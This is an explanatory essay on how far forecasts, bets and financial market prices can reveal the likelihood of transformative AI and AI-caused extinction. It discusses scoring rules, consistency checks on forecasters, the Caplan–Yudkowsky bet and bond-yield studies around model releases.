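The Olympiad result shows how much one outcome should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose Maria was undecided between two accounts of AI progress, and gold-level performance by 2025 had a 2.3% chance under the slower account and an 8.6% chance under the faster one. The likelihood ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 to 1, so her credence in the faster account should rise from 50% to 79%. But the result was improbable under both accounts. If it had a 50% chance under a third, it would favour that account over the faster one by almost 6 to 1.

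In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing over whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for a nearer-term question on which their views differed. They chose whether AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached gold level in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by at least 2 to 1. Someone who had given the two views equal credence should now give Yudkowsky's at least two-thirds.

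Neither ratio applies to extinction, because AI was about equally likely to reach gold level whether or not people will be able to control much more powerful systems later. The two questions are only loosely connected. Christiano, for example, gave AI about the same chance of reaching gold level as the tournament's experts did, but he sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, while the experts' median for extinction was 3%.

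Even someone who trusted all of a group's forecasts more because one came closer would learn little about extinction from the Olympiad result. If Maria trusted experts and superforecasters equally beforehand, averaging their medians would give her a 1.7% probability of extinction. Placing 79% of her trust in the experts afterward would raise it to 2.4%. But she has no good reason to shift her trust this way, since the tournament found no link between accuracy and estimates of existential risk. The medal is relevant to extinction mainly because it suggests that people have less time to prepare.

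### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate the risk that people will lose control of AI is induction from similar cases, but no past event is similar enough. Another is deduction from a model. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Physics provides a similar basis for estimating asteroid risk, but nobody has such a model of AI. Some people estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it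 needs as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether people will lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation. A forecaster's good record on other subjects may not justify trust in such estimates. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because the two subjects have so little in common.

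Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose F and G forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know the probability of every event. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which penalises forecasters by −ln(p) when they gave probability p to what happened. Under the squared rule, it would take about a trillion.

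The numbers are so large because F and G give different answers to only one question in a hundred, and then differ by less than one percentage point. If G's minimum is m, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about:

m² / 4 = 0.01² / 4 = 0.000025 per forecast

Luck typically changes the penalty on a single forecast by about 0.5, which is 20,000 times as much. Averaging over n forecasts reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √n. A fuller calculation with these values gives an answer closer to two billion than a hundred million, which strengthens their point.

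However, the result depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, another gives each a chance of one in a million, and none of the events happens. This record favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

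Tournament organisers could therefore detect people who habitually exaggerate small risks by asking everyone the same large set of questions about rare events. But they couldn't find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so they would still have to assume that people who exaggerate other small risks also exaggerate this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer with a higher figure. Someone who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%. But a government deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost should also multiply the loss by about 5%, so the figure isn't an exaggeration for that purpose.

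Their political argument does not depend on scoring. They argue that a democratic government must explain to people why it is limiting their freedom, and that "the forecasters said 10%" does not count as an explanation. For the same reason, they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They accept forecasts of AI milestones because many of these can be checked against outcomes, which lets forecasters build a relevant track record.

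### Replies on behalf of forecasts

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin defended the use of forecasters more than a year before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They first showed that some popular claims were exaggerated, including the claim that the best amateurs had beaten American intelligence analysts by 30%. They traced this figure to a study that had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'. A fair comparison reduced the advantage to 10%, which could have been chance. In a project on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

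They still thought governments should use forecasters. A probability shows how sure people are, anyone can check a track record, and breaking an issue into precise questions can expose assumptions that officials had missed. Sometimes the reasoning behind a forecast is more useful than the number. These are good reasons to forecast epidemics and wars, where forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. Forecasting extinction still has the benefits of clear questions and open reasoning, but there is no relevant track record to check.

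Ezra Karger, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that politicians who debate the danger from AI already rely on forecasts, because they assume that the risk is big enough to matter or that it isn't. He says that stating the numbers lets people see where they disagree, and compares this to the regular surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that began in the 1960s. Inflation forecasts are easier to check, though, because new figures come out every month. Karger also concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from people.

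Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The best objection came from a reader, who said that uncertainty about the risk applies to their own claims too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know which policies would increase it. They recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to be good if the risk is high.

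Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should defend an expensive restriction by quoting a median forecast. But a government that refuses to use numbers still has to choose, and if it rejects a precaution, it acts as if the probability were too low to warrant it. The experts' middle range, from 0.25% to 12%, is enough to support cheap precautions, but officials need arguments about AI itself to justify expensive ones.

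### Checking forecasts against one another

People can find some mistakes in a set of forecasts without waiting for any outcome, because the laws of probability restrict which forecasts can go together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such restrictions into automatic tests. Five of them apply to claims about AI as follows:

| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
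|---|---|
| A claim and its denial must add up to 100% | 50% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and 60% that it will not |
| Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer | 2% as a percentage, but "1 in 30 million" as odds |
| A claim cannot be more probable than something it implies | 3% for extinction by 2050, but 2% for extinction by 2100 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B) | 80% for superintelligence, 50% for losing control of it if it arrives, but 5% for both |
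| Today's credence must equal the average of the possible later ones | 10% now, but 30% if a model fails a test and 15% if it passes |

To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives a claim probability a and its denial probability b, the measure is:

−2 × ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

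The measure is zero when the probabilities a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is 0.01, which the researchers chose as the point where a forecaster fails the test. For 89% and 1% it is 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the second scores more than five times as high because the measure is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. That suits questions about extinction, where people disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

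The researchers then checked whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. They tested forecasters built from eight language models on questions from two forecasting websites and questions drawn from news articles, all about events in mid-2024. Forecasters that broke the fourth rule more badly also made worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Violations of the first rule predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the link between consistency and accuracy probably arises because stronger models are better at both.

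When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to fit a consistency rule, the model broke that rule less often, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to everything. The tests are therefore useful for finding faults, but they may become less informative if people train forecasters to pass them.

Checks like these matter more as AI forecasters improve. In the spring of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by 20 points a question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). If AI forecasters become better than people, people will find it harder to spot their mistakes by judgement alone. Paleka and colleagues have published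 3,000 checks that anyone can run today, even though some of the questions will not have answers until 2028.

The same method works on people. If the chance of nuclear war is f in every decade, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰. The nuclear specialists of 1997 gave an average of 5% for the first decade, which implies the 40% they gave for the century. The other forecasters gave 13% for the decade, which implies 75% for the century, but they said 42%. They may have expected the danger to decline, and a group's average can look inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Still, the specialists were also more accurate on nuclear weapons.

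But consistency cannot show how high the risk is. Someone who gives nuclear war a 0.5% chance per decade and a 5% chance per century is just as consistent as the specialists, whose estimates were about ten and eight times as high.

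## What bets and market prices reveal

People can state a consistent set of probabilities without believing any of them. Faking a belief is harder when money is at stake, because anyone who bets on a claim they think is false expects to lose.

An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, though. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain that it will, because nobody will be left to collect or spend the dollar.

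### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it did not. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

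Suppose a pessimist gives the end of the world a probability p, and discounts future money at a rate d a year even if the world survives. The bet is attractive when $100 now is worth more than the expected repayment in 13 years:

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)¹³

Solving for p gives p > 1 − (1 + d)¹³ / 2. In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. Caplan (2026) notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he will now double his money in less than four years, which is entered in the table as four years.

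| Discount rate (d) | Credence needed for the 2017 bet | Credence needed for the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The 2017 bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% above inflation, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. That is why the credence needed for the bet falls to zero at 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should do that instead, so turning down Caplan's terms doesn't show that they doubt their own prediction.

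Caplan's side of the bet reveals just as little about how likely he thought doom was. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would have made his savings worthless too, so he only had to compare what the bet and the savings would pay if the world survived. He wrote that he was mainly betting that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%.

Default risk makes the result even harder to interpret. If Caplan thought he had a 25% chance of not being paid if he won, his expected return, assuming the world survives, would fall from 5.5% a year to 3.2%. Another commenter pointed out that this risk may depend on the belief at issue. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

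The calculation also assumes that, apart from the discount, money will be as useful in 2030 as it is now. If Yudkowsky expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, $200 might matter little to him if humanity survived. If he valued each of those dollars half as much as a dollar today, he should take the bet at any credence in extinction above zero.

Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival in order to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record. He had himself lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. He warned readers that the bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The terms might suggest that he gave doom at least a 27% chance by 2030, but a $100 bet made for this reason is weak evidence that he did.

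Caplan also says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 90% sure of extinction within ten years, because that person should be willing to borrow at up to about 26% a year. But a 10% chance over the same period justifies paying only about one extra percentage point of interest a year. Most worried people give figures closer to 10% than to 90%, so their ordinary finances are consistent with what they say.

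Some bets avoid the problem of collection by covering outcomes short of extinction. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if the change is dramatic enough in either direction, for example if world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. He can collect after a boom, or after a disaster that leaves people and money behind. The bet is therefore better evidence of whether he expects dramatic change than of how likely he thinks extinction is.

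### Why people would stop saving

A bet involves two people, whereas interest rates depend on the decisions of millions of savers and borrowers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect to be dead have none. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest. The standard equation for this is the Ramsey rule:

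r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and it includes their chance of dying. σ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. The danger of extinction also raises the interest rate, but through ρ. If there were a 50% chance that everyone would die within a year, a lender would need 100% interest to break even on average.

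At the end of 2022 the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. The table shows how much different expectations would add to the 30-year rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
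| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years, and that market prices implied it was not very likely within 30 to 50. If the markets were wrong, investors could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise.

The theory has more support for growth than for extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to show that higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth. Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so the evidence there comes from how individuals behave. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, for example, people saved more.

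In other economists' models, interest rates can fall even when growth rises. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more.

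By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real interest rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was still within historical norms and far lower than it would be if investors expected growth of 30% a year. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected growth of 5%. He also acknowledged that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars, and their careers, on a transformation that bond investors did not seem to expect.

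### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how rates changed around the release of new AI models. The first version covered 15 releases, as MIT Sloan reported, and a July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The paper measures yields on US government bonds, which are the returns buyers get if they hold the bonds until they mature. If the releases made either explosive growth or extinction seem more likely, yields should have risen.

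Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that changes as large as those from three weeks before a release to three weeks after would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For six weeks on either side, the probability was 13%. This is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence that the fall was more than chance.

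Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, but not around the 13 after which they expected it later.

In a simple model, the average release would have had to lower investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the drops in that chance add up to 2.93 points. Investors would therefore have had to start by putting the chance at 2.93% a year or more, or at least 59% over 30 years, and then become less worried or less hopeful as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with what Chow and colleagues inferred from the low rates of 2022.

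Andrews and Farboodi checked whether extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If only the chance of extinction changed, both prices would move by the same proportion and their ratio would stay the same. For bonds of nine years or more, the ratio did change around releases, so investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which people survive and still need money.

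Maresca's model is one of several other explanations that fit the fall in yields. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain. A third is that faster growth would make US government bonds safer by making the debt easier to repay. If so, insurance against a US default should also have become cheaper around the same releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

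Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes the result even harder to interpret. He added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may think that open models will spread the benefits of AI more widely, or that they are more dangerous. Since open and closed models use similar technology, the pattern could also be unrelated to beliefs about what AI will eventually do. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back.

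### What prices leave out

Investors notice new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1 percentage points in the three trading days around 29 releases from leading developers. Around 36 releases from other developers, the difference was only 0.3 points.

But share prices mostly reflect who investors expect to make money. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese models that came close to the best in the world. DeepSeek R1 was unusually cheap to train and run, and shares in chip and data-centre companies fell sharply because investors expected less demand for computing. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, and the reaction was more concentrated among rival Chinese AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Hedging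 the Singularity*, a paper written mostly by AI agents, suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking away their income, so high prices need not reflect optimism.

Many traders may never have formed a view about extinction. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* told bond investors to worry about oil prices, inflation and government borrowing rather than losing control of AI. That may be sensible advice for a bond fund manager, but prices set by people who follow it contain little information about the risk of extinction.

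Traders also have little reason to investigate that risk, because they can't profit from being right about it. Suppose Maria is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035, and bets that interest rates will rise before then. She gains only if enough other people become frightened while she still has time to spend the money. If they don't, her best plan is to save less, and one person's savings are too small to move the market. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection requires both a very sudden catastrophe and traders who are slow to see it coming. But many pessimists expect the danger to stay hidden until late, so the objection is strongest in the scenario they fear. It is weaker for predictions of how soon advanced AI will arrive, because people who foresaw rapid progress could buy shares in chipmakers and enjoy the profits.

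Even when prices move as the theory predicts, expectations of transformative AI may not be the cause. The rise in the 30-year real rate from 1.6% to 2.75% is about what Chow and colleagues' model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, though lower investment in housing offsets this for now. Companies can borrow heavily to build data centres without anyone expecting economic growth of 30% a year.

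Low interest rates are still some evidence against very short timelines. Suppose Leila thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. She expects a 90% chance of seeing rates like those of March 2026 if it won't arrive by then, and a 30% chance even if it will, because investors may be slow to notice. Seeing those rates should lower her estimate to 25%. She should then consider evidence that investors did not have in March, such as METR's findings at Anthropic.

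Interest rates are a much weaker guide to the risk of catastrophe. In Chow and colleagues' model, the 30-year rate is 5.8% if transformative AI has no chance of causing extinction and 6.3% if it is certain to, so even a very high rate would not show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. The extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament would change rates by less than bond yields often move in a day. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction would add about 0.04 percentage points, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005.
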